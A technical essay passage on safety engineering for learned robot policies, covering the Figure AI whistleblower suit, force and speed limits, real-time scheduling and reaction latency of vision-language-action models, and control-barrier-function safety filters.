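On 21 November 2025, Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot company Figure AI, sued the company in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that Figure AI abruptly fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had rejected several of his proposals to reduce risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

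Gruendel's complaint alleges that he warned executives the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). Landymore, in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, reports his further claim that impact tests on the Figure 02 robot produced forces twenty times higher than the threshold of pain. Robotics & Automation News (2025) puts the alleged forces at more than double what it takes to break an adult skull. The complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that cut a gash into a steel refrigerator door, a quarter of an inch deep according to Ngo and three quarters according to Robotics & Automation News.

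Figure AI denies the allegations. The company says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will show in court that his claims are false (Thubron, *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*). Gruendel is seeking damages and a jury trial. These reports all describe the newly filed complaint, and no ruling or trial date seems to have become public since, so the claims remain untested.

Forces of this size would not be surprising. Even DLR's light arm produced kilonewtons in its crash tests, and a humanoid is much heavier. But the published claims omit details an engineer would need to assess them, such as the speed and effective mass of the limb, the stiffness and area of the surface it struck, and whether that surface could recoil. Without these, "twenty times the threshold of pain" could describe a robot in its normal working mode or a deliberate test at full speed with the limits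 switched off. The difference matters because many machines in homes and factories can break a bone if nothing limits them.

If accurate, the allegations weaken the separation argument in particular, because they concern the body's speed, mass and torque and the limits the company chose to put on them, rather than a neural network misunderstanding an instruction. The argument depends on people being able to trust that part of the robot. Gruendel also alleges that executives "gutted" a safety plan he had presented. Limits in the lower layers protect people only if the company sets them low enough and leaves them in place.

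### Judging the second premise

The premise can hold at low speed. At 0.25 m/s, a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg strikes a free hand with a force of about 51 newtons, a chest with 112 and a head with 139. If it traps a hand against a table while its controller pushes with 50 newtons, the force peaks at 272 newtons, just within the 280 allowed for brief contact, and then settles at 50. These results require no collision detection and no assumption about the policy, provided that the speed limit applies to every link and the robot's effective mass never exceeds 10 kg, even in the worst pose with the heaviest load.

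The speed limits built into an arm are much higher. The base joint of the Franka arm can turn at 2.62 rad/s, which moves a point 0.6 m from its axis at almost 1.6 m/s. At that speed, a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg would hit a person's chest with a force of about 700 newtons, two and a half times the force limit. Someone therefore has to set a lower speed limit for the application and prevent the software that runs the policy from changing it.

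Collision detection can shorten a contact, but it is too slow to reduce the first peak of a hard impact. Its thresholds also depend on how the policy moves the robot and what the robot picks up, so a safety case that relies on detection to stay within the injury limits has to be reviewed again when the policy changes. A safety case that relies on speed, mass and a force cap avoids that review, but its evidence covers only blunt contact with people about as robust as the adult volunteers.

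A robot limited to 0.25 m/s takes eight seconds to carry a cup two metres. It can move faster while nobody is within reach, but then its safety depends on detecting people early enough to slow down.

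## Real-time scheduling and reaction time

A robot that slows down when someone comes near may do so too late, either because the control loop that enforces its speed and force limits runs behind schedule or because the robot notices the person too late. Engineers call both real-time problems, but they are independent. For example, a controller can reliably send a command every millisecond while each command is based on a camera image that is half a second old. The third premise of the separation argument is that the lower layers enforce their limits in time, which requires the control loop to run on schedule and the robot to detect people soon enough.

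### Hard and soft deadlines

A deadline is the time by which a computation must finish for its result to be valid. *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment* (Liu and Layland, 1973) calls a system hard real-time if it must guarantee that every task finishes within a fixed time, and soft real-time if a statistical distribution of response times is acceptable. *Real-Time System Scheduling* (Audsley and Burns) distinguishes the two by how the value of a result changes over time. A result that misses a soft deadline is worth less but compromises nothing. In a safety-critical system, a late result does damage that outweighs any benefit it could have brought on time.

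The physics of the robot determines how much delay it can tolerate. If the hand moves at 0.25 m/s against a virtual spring of 3,000 N/m, each millisecond of delay puts the commanded force off by up to 0.75 newtons, so one late cycle is harmless. After 100 late cycles the error can reach 75 newtons, above the 50-newton force cap in the earlier examples.

To prove that a task always meets its deadline, an engineer needs its worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on the given hardware when nothing interrupts it. The average execution time is not enough. Audsley and Burns give the example of a task that needs 100 ms of processor time on average but 300 ms in extreme cases.

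### Checking a schedule

Several tasks usually share one processor. In the scheme that Liu and Layland analysed first, each task repeats at a fixed period and has a fixed priority, and the processor interrupts whatever it is doing when a higher-priority task becomes ready. They proved that the best fixed order gives tasks with shorter periods higher priority. If any fixed order meets all the deadlines, this one does too. They also proved that $n$ tasks in this order always meet their deadlines if

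$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{C_i}{T_i} \;\le\; n\left(2^{1/n}-1\right)$$

where $C_i$ is a task's execution time and $T_i$ its period, which is also its deadline. The left side is the load on the processor. The limit is 83% for two tasks and 78% for three, and it approaches 69% for many.

A processor can miss deadlines below full load because its idle time may come at the wrong moment. Suppose one task needs 4.1 ms every 10 ms and a second needs 5.9 ms every 14.1 ms. The load is only 83%, but the first task runs twice during the second's first period, leaving exactly the 5.9 ms that the second needs. If the second task took any longer, it would miss its deadline, although the processor would still be idle for about a sixth of the time overall. When each period is a multiple of all the shorter ones, the processor can be fully loaded without missing deadlines.

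The table shows an example for a robot arm. The monitor checks speeds and forces against their limits.

| Task | Period | Execution time | Load | Longest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1 ms | 0.3 ms | 30% | 0.3 ms |
| State estimation | 2 ms | 0.5 ms | 25% | 0.8 ms |
| Monitor | 10 ms | 2 ms | 20% | 5.0 ms |
| Camera processing | 33.3 ms | 8 ms | 24% | 35.8 ms |

The first three tasks load the processor to 75%, so they pass the test for three tasks. The camera task raises the load to 99%, well above the limit of 76% for four tasks. The test is sufficient but not necessary, so a set of tasks can exceed the limit and still meet every deadline.

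An exact answer requires response-time analysis. Liu and Layland proved that a task takes longest when it becomes ready at the same moment as all the tasks with higher priority, so an engineer has to check only that case. The longest response time $R_i$ is the smallest value that satisfies

$$R_i = C_i + \sum_{j} \left\lceil \frac{R_i}{T_j} \right\rceil C_j$$

where the sum covers the higher-priority tasks and the brackets mean rounding up. The sum is the time that these tasks take from task $i$ before it finishes. Because $R_i$ appears on both sides, the engineer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the value stops changing. For the monitor, a first guess of 2 ms gives 3.1, then 4.2, then 5.0, where it stays. In the worst case, the camera task has to wait for 36 runs of the control task, 18 of state estimation and four of the monitor. With its own 8 ms, it takes 35.8 ms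 and misses its deadline by 2.5 ms. The other three tasks still meet theirs.

A small change would let the camera task meet its deadline. If the task took 7.5 ms instead of 8 ms, it would finish after 30.0 ms, just before the other three tasks all become ready again. Processing a frame every 40 ms instead of every 33.3 ms would also work, because 40 is a multiple of the other periods.

With fixed priorities, a low-priority task cannot delay a high-priority one, so the camera task cannot make the control loop late. This provides a separation argument within the processor. Running whichever task has the nearest deadline can instead use the whole processor, so all four tasks would meet their deadlines at 99% load. But if the camera task then took 9 ms, the load would rise to 102%, and the delay could fall on any task, including the control loop, whereas with fixed priorities it would fall on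 the camera task.

Tasks with shorter periods get higher priority, however, even when they are less important. A person detector running every 50 ms on the same processor would have the lowest priority and be the first task to run late.

### Where the assumptions fail

Liu and Layland's proofs assume that tasks do not depend on each other. Real tasks share data, which programmers protect with locks so that one task cannot read it while another is changing it. Suppose the control task and the camera task both use the latest joint readings. If the camera task holds the lock when the control task needs it, the control task has to wait for the copy to finish. Copying a few numbers takes only microseconds, but the monitor, which has a higher priority than the camera task and does not need the lock, can interrupt the copy and run for 2 ms. The control task waits all this time and misses two deadlines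 in a row.

This failure is called priority inversion, because a high-priority task waits for a medium-priority one that it shares nothing with. In 1997 it caused the computer on NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander to reset repeatedly. Engineers fixed it from Earth by turning on priority inheritance, which temporarily gives a task holding a lock the priority of the most important task waiting for that lock. With priority inheritance, the monitor cannot interrupt the copy, so the control task waits no longer than the copy takes. An engineer can add this maximum wait to the response-time equation.

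*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes a program for running learned policies in which two threads share such a lock. One thread supplies an action to the robot every 20 ms, while the other computes the next action chunk. The second thread releases the lock while the neural network runs, so the first normally waits only for a brief exchange of data. But if another program interrupts the second thread while it holds the lock, the robot gets no new action until that program finishes.

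The proofs also assume that execution times are known. On a modern processor, the same code can take longer when its data are not in the cache, and even a million test runs may not include the longest possible time. Running a neural network on the same chip makes this problem worse. A policy with 3.3 billion parameters occupies more than 6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is too much for any cache, so each run reads a large amount of data from main memory. If the control tasks use the same memory, they have to wait for it. In the example, a slowdown of more than a third would push the combined load of control, state estimation and monitoring above 100%. The monitor has the lowest priority of the three, so its check on speed and force would be the first to run late.

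On a shared chip, replacing the network changes the memory traffic and therefore the timing of the control tasks. A developer who installs a new model has to measure those tasks' execution times again, which separation was meant to avoid. The usual remedy is to run the policy on a separate computer. Black and colleagues did this and measured each part of the delay on a mobile robot. The network took 97 ms on average, data transfer 21 ms, resizing images on the robot's own small computer 11 ms, and everything else 10 ms. The network's time varied the least, with a standard deviation of 0.2 ms, compared with 5 ms for resizing. But the figures come from 50 runs, too few to establish a worst case.

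### Watchdogs and held commands

Schedulability analysis does not cover crashes, so robots also have watchdogs. A watchdog is a timer that a program must reset at regular intervals. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and triggers a fixed response, such as a protective stop. The timer needs its own hardware, or the fault that stops the program could also stop the timer. The timeout adds to the robot's stopping distance. With a timeout of 50 ms, an arm moving at 1 m/s can travel 5 cm before it starts to brake.

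A watchdog detects missing messages, but a message can arrive on time and still be based on old data. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a control layer reads the policy's latest target 100 times a second, limits large jumps and passes the target to the arm. If the policy froze, a layer like this could keep sending the last target indefinitely, and its messages would keep resetting any watchdog downstream. A better check is to label each command with the time of the camera image it was based on, so that the control layer can reject commands that are too old.

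What the arm does before the timeout depends on which kind of command the controller repeats. A held position stops the arm, although it may keep pressing on whatever is in the way, while a held velocity or torque can keep it moving. With an action chunk, the arm can also carry out the rest of the plan. In Black and colleagues' robot experiments, half a second of the old chunk remained when the network began to compute the next one. If the network took longer than that, the robot would run out of actions and need a fallback.

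### How old the information is

A learned policy responds slowly to events even if every computation finishes on time. Reaction time is the delay between an event and the first robot action that depends on it. Inference means running the network to turn a new observation into actions, and the inference delay $\Delta_{\text{infer}}$ is the time from sending the observation to receiving the actions. *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that reaction time includes both this delay and the time between the event and the start of the next inference.

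Suppose the robot carries out $s$ actions from each chunk, which takes a time $\Delta_{\text{exec}}$. In asynchronous execution the network computes the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one, so a new inference begins every $\Delta_{\text{exec}}$. An event just before an inference begins is in the observation and affects the robot after $\Delta_{\text{infer}}$. An event just after it begins has to wait almost a full $\Delta_{\text{exec}}$ for the next one. Events in the world are not synchronised with the network, so every waiting time in between is equally likely. The reaction time therefore has a uniform distribution:

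$$\Delta_{\text{react}} \sim \mathcal{U}\left(\Delta_{\text{infer}},\; \Delta_{\text{infer}}+\Delta_{\text{exec}}\right)$$

Its mean is $\Delta_{\text{infer}} + \tfrac12\Delta_{\text{exec}}$.

With an inference delay of 100 ms and 25 actions per chunk at 50 actions a second, $\Delta_{\text{exec}}$ is 500 ms. The reaction time ranges from 100 to 600 ms, with a mean of 350 ms. A person walking toward the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 0.56 m in the mean reaction time and 0.96 m in the longest. In normal operation, the image used to compute each action is also 100 to 600 ms old when the robot executes that action, so a check on command age must allow up to 600 ms to avoid stopping a robot that is working correctly.

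In synchronous execution, the robot finishes its actions, stops and waits for the next chunk. An inference begins every $\Delta_{\text{infer}}+\Delta_{\text{exec}}$, so the reaction time in the example ranges from 100 to 700 ms. The mean is 400 ms, only 50 ms longer than before. Letting the robot move while the network computes removes the pauses but reduces the mean reaction time by only half the inference delay.

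These figures are optimistic because they assume a constant inference delay and leave out the time the arm needs to respond to a new command. The formula also gives only the earliest action that could depend on the event, and the policy may well produce the same action as before.

### Smooth motion and fast reaction

Asynchronous execution creates a new problem because the arm is moving when one chunk replaces another. In an example from Black and colleagues, the old chunk takes the hand over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath. Switching between them requires a violent jump, and averaging them can produce a poor path. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) explains that the company's earlier models avoided the problem by running synchronously, so each chunk started from rest.

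Real-time chunking, the method in both publications, makes the new chunk fit the old one. It works like this:

1. After the robot has carried out a minimum number of actions, 25 in the robot experiments, a background thread takes the latest observation and starts an inference.
2. The software predicts how many actions the robot will carry out before the new chunk is ready. As a cautious estimate, it uses the longest of the last ten delays.
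3. It freezes that many actions at the start of the new chunk to the values in the old chunk, since the robot will have carried them out by then.
4. The network fills in the rest, much as an image model fills in a missing part of a picture. The software steers the actions that overlap with the old chunk toward their old values, strongly at first and then less and less.
5. When the new chunk is ready, the robot switches to it after the frozen actions.

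Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking with the π0.5 model on six two-armed tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and making a bed. The trials took 28 hours of robot time. Real-time chunking performed the same motion 20% faster than synchronous execution. When the team added 100 or 200 ms of artificial delay, synchronous execution slowed down steadily, but real-time chunking completed as much work per minute as before, even with total delays above 300 ms. At these delays, two versions of a method that averages overlapping chunks made the arms oscillate so much that they triggered the robot's protective stop. The stop, a lower layer, contained a fault in the software above it, as the separation argument requires.

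None of this makes the robot react faster to a person. The added 200 ms left the work rate unchanged, but by the formula it raised the mean reaction time from about 360 to 560 ms and the longest from about 610 to 810 ms. Steering toward the old plan may delay a visible response further. With a predicted delay of six actions, the first action that can respond to the new image is steered toward its old value with a weight of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight takes another nine actions, or 180 ms, to fall to 0.19. This steering is useful for folding shirts, where a sudden change of plan is usually a mistake, but it may slow the change of plan needed when someone steps in front of the arm.

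### Faster policies

Lu and colleagues reduce the inference delay itself. Models such as π0.5 refine a whole chunk of actions together, so the first action is normally ready only after all ten refining steps. They found that the first few actions settle much sooner than the later ones, because the current image and the arm's current position largely determine those early actions. Their method, FASTER, finishes the first action after one step and sends it to the robot while the network refines the others. The table compares FASTER with ordinary asynchronous execution on two graphics cards, at 30 actions a second and with the smallest workable number of actions per chunk.

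| Model and graphics card | Time to first action | Mean reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, RTX 4090 | 80 ms, reduced to 62 | 130 ms, reduced to 112 |
| π0.5, RTX 4060 | 303 ms, reduced to 239 | 470 ms, reduced to 372 |
| X-VLA, RTX 4090 | 114 ms, reduced to 45 | 180 ms, reduced to 78 |
| X-VLA, RTX 4060 | 400 ms, reduced to 129 | 600 ms, reduced to 229 |

The tenfold acceleration advertised in the paper refers to the number of refining steps before the first action. For π0.5 the mean reaction time fell by only 14% on the faster graphics card and 21% on the slower one, because the part of the network that processes the images still has to run first. The choice of card made a bigger difference than the method. With FASTER on the slower card, π0.5 still takes about 505 ms to react in the worst case, during which a walking person covers 0.8 m. The gain was useful in table tennis, where the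 arm began its swing earlier and hit the ball at a better angle. The synchronous version did not respond to the balls.

Adding a second, much smaller network reduces reaction time further. In *Catch Me If You Can* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the large model computes 16 actions but leaves out the last refining step. Just before each action, a small network completes this step in 2 ms, using the newest camera image. The paper gives the mean reaction time as 2 ms plus half a control interval, compared with 80 ms plus eight intervals for GR00T, the large model on its own. At 20 actions a second, that is 27 ms compared with 480 ms. On simulated tasks with moving targets, the average success rate rose from 27.5% to 85%. On a real arm, which had to pick up bread, catch a rolling can and drop a drink into a moving cup, it rose from 51% to 73%.

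The small network can adjust a plan but not replace it. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that one corrective step may not be enough if the original chunk is far from a valid solution or the target moves abruptly just before contact. The 27 ms reaction time therefore applies to small corrections. If someone leans into the path of a reach, the robot may still need a new plan from the large model to abandon it, and would have to wait for that model to run.

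Responding sooner to new images also did not reliably make robots better at catching moving objects. Li and colleagues compared several methods, all adapted to π0.5, on simulated tasks and a real Franka arm. One task was to pick a red cube from a conveyor belt. When the robot carried out ten actions per chunk, synchronous policies succeeded in 20% of trials and asynchronous ones in 60–75%. FASTER did no better than real-time chunking, even though it delivered its first action after about 0.1 seconds in a separate timing test, compared with 0.33. The best method joins successive chunks into a smooth curve. On the fastest belt, its success rate rose from 13% to 93% when the team raised the action rate from 20 to 30 per second, while FASTER's rose from 0 to 33%. Each of these success rates comes from only 15 trials, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

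One of Li and colleagues' policies performed worse when it received new images more often. The first few actions of each chunk barely moved the arm. If a new chunk replaced the old one after five actions, the network received almost the same image and predicted the same slow start, so the arm made little progress. Successful runs took 15.1 seconds on average with five actions executed per chunk and 8.6 seconds with 15. By Lu and colleagues' formula, the mean reaction time was about 270 ms with five actions and 520 ms with 15. A developer who tunes this policy for task performance will therefore choose the setting with the slower reaction.

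Software that automatically chooses how many actions to carry out before taking a new image can create a similar conflict. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that π0.5 relied on the same parts of the image, with almost the same weights, for every action in a chunk, so the later actions used information that was going out of date. In simulation, success was highest when the robot carried out an intermediate number of actions before taking a new image. The paper's method estimates this number separately for each chunk. In a demonstration, it chose more actions while the arm reached across the table and fewer while it grasped or placed an object. This suits the task, but an arm often moves fastest when it is reaching across free space, so its reaction time would be longest when a collision with a person would be most forceful.

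### Keeping a safe distance

Industrial safety engineers treat detecting people as a separate function. In speed and separation monitoring, a sensor measures how far away people are, and the robot slows down or stops before anyone can reach it while it is moving dangerously. ISO/TS 15066 gives the protective separation distance as

$$S_p = v_h\,(T_r+T_s) + v_r\,T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed toward the robot, $v_r$ the robot's speed toward the person, $T_r$ the time from when the person enters the sensor's range until the robot starts braking, $T_s$ the time the robot takes to stop and $S_s$ the distance it covers while stopping. $C$ allows for how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Engineers usually set $v_h$ to 1.6 m/s if they do not measure it.

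Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s and brakes evenly to a stop in 0.2 seconds, covering 0.1 m. If a dedicated sensor and its safety controller start the braking within 0.1 seconds, the terms before the three allowances come to

$$1.6\,(0.1+0.2) + 1\,(0.1) + 0.1 = 0.68\ \text{m}$$

If the learned policy from the earlier example is the detector, $T_r$ can reach 0.6 seconds, and the same terms come to 1.98 m. Each extra 100 ms of reaction time adds 26 cm. The policy's mean reaction time of 0.35 seconds would give 1.33 m, but because the distribution is uniform, half of all reactions would take longer than the mean.

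The policy must also recognise when to stop. A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is in front of it without having to identify it. Its manufacturer specifies a maximum response time and a rated probability of failure, and the safety controller stops the robot if the signal is lost. A policy trained by imitation learns to avoid people only if its training data include examples of avoiding them. None of these studies of faster policies reports what happens when a person steps in front of the arm. The fastest conveyor belt in Li and colleagues' tests moved at 5 cm/s, about a thirtieth of walking speed.

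Dedicated sensors have weaknesses too. A scanner that sweeps a horizontal plane at ankle height does not detect someone leaning over a counter, and it can mistake a chair or a dog for a person. The allowance $C$ for such a scanner can be as large as an adult's arm length, which would more than double the distance of 0.68 m. In a small kitchen, the robot would then be in its slow mode whenever anyone was in the room. Cameras with separate person-detection software can distinguish people from chairs, but that software is usually a neural network as well, and its errors would need the same scrutiny as the policy's. It is still easier to test than a policy, because it only reports where people are.

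### Can the lower layers act in time?

The third premise can hold for limits on commanded force and speed. An engineer can run the control loop and the monitor on a dedicated processor, bound their execution times and lock waits, and prove from these bounds that every cycle finishes on time. A separate watchdog covers crashes. The proof does not depend on how the policy works or how quickly it reacts. The premise is much weaker if the policy runs on the same chip, because every new model can change the timing of the control loop and the monitor.

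Limits that apply only when a person is near depend on detecting people. The premise holds for these limits if a rated sensor detects people and the lower layers slow the robot without waiting for the policy. It fails if the policy has to detect people, because the policy's reaction time varies from one event to the next, depends on the graphics card and the network connection, and changes when a developer retunes the number of actions per chunk to improve task success. Even if a policy reacted within 30 ms, separate evidence would be needed that it reacts to people at all.

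The policy may perform worse when a lower-level controller slows the robot. Physical Intelligence found that pauses between action chunks harm performance because the training data contain no such pauses, and a sudden drop in speed when someone walks past could have the same effect. The robot may then drop the cup or fail to pick it up. If the limits still hold, this is a failed task, which is acceptable under the separation argument unless the failure is itself dangerous, as when a dropped cup of boiling water could scald someone.

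## Safety filters between the policy and the controller

Limits on force and speed make contact milder but do not prevent it, so a robot that stays within both can still push a glass off the counter. To prevent contact, engineers can add a safety filter between the policy and the tracking controller. The filter checks each command before the arm carries it out and changes it as little as possible to satisfy stated constraints. This works only if the fourth premise of the separation argument holds, because a safe command must exist at every step and the robot must be able to detect when the policy's command is unsafe.

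### The barrier condition

An engineer first expresses safety as a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state $x$ that is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The safe set is all states with $h(x) \ge 0$. For example, $h$ could be the distance between the hand and a glass, minus a 2 cm margin. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define safety as forward invariance of this set, meaning that a robot that starts in the set never leaves it.

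In the 1940s, Nagumo proved that a set is invariant exactly when $\dot h \ge 0$ everywhere on its boundary. This rule restricts the hand only once it has reached the boundary, when it may be moving too fast to stop. The modern condition applies throughout the safe set:

$$\dot h(x) \;\ge\; -\alpha\,h(x)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses, although the general theory also allows other increasing functions of $h$ in place of $\alpha h$. The condition lets $h$ fall quickly while it is large, but not at all once it reaches zero. If $h$ falls as fast as the condition allows, it follows $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which approaches zero but never reaches it.

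If some available command satisfies the condition in every state, $h$ is a control barrier function. The main theorem is that any controller that satisfies the condition keeps the robot in the safe set, provided that its commands do not change abruptly with the state and the gradient of $h$ is not zero on the boundary. If noise pushes the robot out of the set, the same condition brings it back, because the right side of the condition is positive when $h$ is negative, so $h$ must rise.

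To turn the condition into a filter, the engineer needs a model of how a command $u$ moves the robot, usually $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u$. The filter then solves

$$\min_u\; \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

The filter solves a quadratic program, an optimisation with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. A computer can solve a small one in about a millisecond. If the policy's command already satisfies the constraint, the filter passes it on unchanged. Suppose the policy moves the hand at 0.4 m/s toward a glass and 0.3 m/s sideways, with $h$ at 0.1 m and $\alpha$ at 2 per second. The filter cuts the speed toward the glass to $\alpha h = 0.2$ m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. Each further obstacle adds one constraint. The program does not depend on how the policy arrived at its command,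 so an engineer can analyse the filter without knowing anything about the policy.

The program considers only the next command, so it can lead the robot into a dead end. If the glass stands exactly between the hand and its goal, there is no sideways motion to preserve, so the hand slows and stops in front of the glass. Predictive filters avoid some dead ends by searching for a safe sequence of commands over a longer period. *SafeFlowMPC*, for example, combines a learned trajectory generator with online optimisation. Reachability-based filters compute in advance every state from which the motors can still avoid a collision, and intervene only at the edge of that set. The computation grows steeply with the number of joints, so some versions learn the set with a neural network. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLPSA* that the safety of such a filter depends on how faithful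 the learned model is.

### One dimension and the brakes

Suppose a hand moves straight toward a wall at distance $d$, and let $h = d$. The distance shrinks at the hand's speed $v$, so the barrier condition becomes

$$v \le \alpha\,d$$

The filter therefore caps the speed $v$ at $\alpha d$, in proportion to the distance $d$. A hand moving at the cap has to slow down as $d$ shrinks, and differentiating $v = \alpha d$ gives the required deceleration, $\alpha v = \alpha^2 d$.

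At 0.2 m from the wall, with $\alpha = 2$ per second, the filter allows 0.4 m/s, and the arm must brake at 0.8 m/s². With $\alpha = 10$, the filter allows 2 m/s, and the arm must brake at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity. If the arm can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 0.4 m to stop from 2 m/s, so it hits the wall at 1.4 m/s, even though every command up to the impact satisfied the constraint. The theorem does not cover this robot, because in the model behind $v \le \alpha d$ the controller can set speed instantly.

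An engineer can fix this by also limiting the top speed. The required braking is $\alpha v$, so an arm that can brake at 5 m/s² and never exceeds 1 m/s can use any $\alpha$ up to 5. The engineer can instead build the braking limit into the barrier, which gives $v \le \sqrt{2ad}$, where $a$ is the maximum deceleration. Franka's speed limit near the end of a joint's range has this form. A small $\alpha$ makes the robot gentler but slower in clutter. With $\alpha = 2$, a hand 2 cm from a bottle may approach it at no more than 4 cm/s.

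If an obstacle, such as a person, approaches at speed $w$, the limit tightens to $v \le \alpha d - w$. At a distance of 0.2 m, with $\alpha = 2$ and a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the hand has to retreat at 1.2 m/s or more. A robot limited to 0.25 m/s to keep collisions mild cannot retreat that fast, so it cannot avoid some collisions.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem is about a mathematical model and applies to a real robot only if several assumptions all hold. One is that the filter has the true state, including the obstacles' positions. If a camera places a bottle 5 cm farther away than it is, the calculated $h$ is still 5 cm when the hand touches the bottle. With $\alpha = 2$, the filter would let the hand keep pushing forward at 10 cm/s.

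The filter's model of the robot must also be accurate. A filter that represents only the hand will not stop the forearm from sweeping a glass off the table. Adding the forearm is hard because a seven-joint arm can make the same hand motion with different elbow motions. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) predicts the forearm's motion by assuming the smallest joint speeds that produce the commanded hand motion. The prediction is approximate because the simulated arm's controller does not always choose those speeds.

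The filter works only if at least one command within the motors' limits satisfies all the constraints. When a person walks toward the robot's hand faster than it can retreat, the filter's quadratic program has no solution, and the software needs a fallback rule. Agarwal and Raghunathan's implementation records the event and executes the policy's original command, so the filter gives no protection when the danger is greatest. Other filters stop the robot or switch to another controller.

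The filter must also run often enough, because the arm holds its last command between updates. Holding $v = \alpha d$ for a time $T$ covers a fraction $\alpha T$ of the distance $d$ to the obstacle. With $\alpha = 10$ and 20 updates a second, the arm can cover half the remaining distance between updates. If the filter ran only once per action chunk, every 400 ms, it would permit a motion four times the distance to the obstacle.

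Finally, the controller below the filter must follow the filtered command. If the hand moves toward the obstacle faster than commanded by up to $\varepsilon$, the barrier condition weakens to $\dot h \ge -\alpha h - \varepsilon$, and $h$ can fall to $-\varepsilon/\alpha$. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows more generally that under disturbances only an enlarged version of the safe set remains invariant. With an error of 0.05 m/s, the hand can overshoot by 2.5 cm at $\alpha = 2$ and by 5 mm at $\alpha = 10$. An engineer can add this distance to the safety margin. A larger $\alpha$ reduces the distance but requires harder braking. Impedance control deliberately makes tracking less accurate. At a stiffness of 500 N/m, someone who leans on the hand with 20 N moves it 4 cm from its set-point, possibly into the obstacle.

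### Filters for vision-language-action models

A filter that kept the hand away from everything would prevent it from picking anything up. Every filter for a manipulating robot therefore needs to know which objects the robot may touch, and the answer depends on the instruction. In AEGIS, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *VLSA*, a vision-language model makes this decision once, at the start of the task:

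1. The model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to obstruct the robot.
2. An object detector finds that object in the images from two cameras.
3. Depth measurements turn its pixels into points in space. The software discards the farthest 20% as outliers and keeps the largest cluster.
4. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid around these points, and represents the hand by a second ellipsoid.
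5. A quadratic program adjusts each of the policy's commands to keep the two ellipsoids apart. It runs 20 times a second with $\alpha = 10$.

The program took 0.36 ms on average, less than 2% of the total computing time. The high $\alpha$ is less risky here than in the wall example because the model multiplies each command by 0.2. If commands lie between −1 and 1, the hand moves at no more than 0.2 m/s along each axis and needs to brake at only 2 m/s².

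Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS with π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark they built by adding obstacles such as milk cartons, wine bottles and mugs to 16 simulated LIBERO tasks. Each task has a Level I version, with the obstacle close to the target object, and a Level II version, with the obstacle in the robot's path. Running each version 50 times gives 1,600 runs. A run counts as a collision if the obstacle moves, but the run continues and can still count as a success.

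The share of runs without a collision rose from 18.69% to 77.85%, and task success rose from 50.88% to 68.13%. The paper reports these gains as 59.16% and 17.25%, but they are percentage points. Avoiding collisions also raised task success because a toppled carton often lands on the target or blocks it. The robot still collided in 22% of runs, even though the tests simplified the geometry by not letting its hand rotate.

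Two other teams ran AEGIS and found slightly more collisions. Agarwal and Raghunathan, using a different vision-language model, found collisions in 30.75% of runs. Wilkinson and colleagues found collisions in 27% of runs when they let the hand rotate, ran the filter at 100 Hz and gave it the correct name of the obstacle. Both teams also reported how many runs succeeded without a collision, which Hu and colleagues did not. Only 50% and 54% of runs did so, compared with 15% and 18% without a filter.

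AEGIS locates the obstacle once, so its information is out of date as soon as the obstacle moves. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the slow vision-language model by reading the target from the policy itself. A VLA's attention heads weigh how much each part of the image counts toward the output. The team recorded all the heads of π0.5 during four runs and picked the one that concentrated most on the object the robot was approaching. At every step, the filter adds up this head's attention to each object over recent images. If one object receives clearly more than the others, the filter exempts it and treats everything else as an obstacle. Otherwise, it treats every object as an obstacle. A separate network tracks where all the objects are.

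The team added a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which an obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds during the task. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the collision rate was 76% without a filter, 71% with a filter that kept the obstacle's true starting position, and 27% with the attention-guided filter. The paper's headline gain of 43% is the difference between the two filters in percentage points. In the two levels with still obstacles, the attention-guided filter collided in 27% of runs and the filter with true starting positions in 21%. The attention-guided filter's computing time averaged 49.3 ms in a control period of 50 ms, so some steps probably take too long.

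This design conflicts with the separation argument. The policy's attention determines what the filter protects, so an error in the policy can remove protection from the object the robot is about to hit. If the policy mistakes a vase for the cup and reaches for it, the filter exempts the vase. An engineer who replaces the policy also has to choose and test a new attention head.

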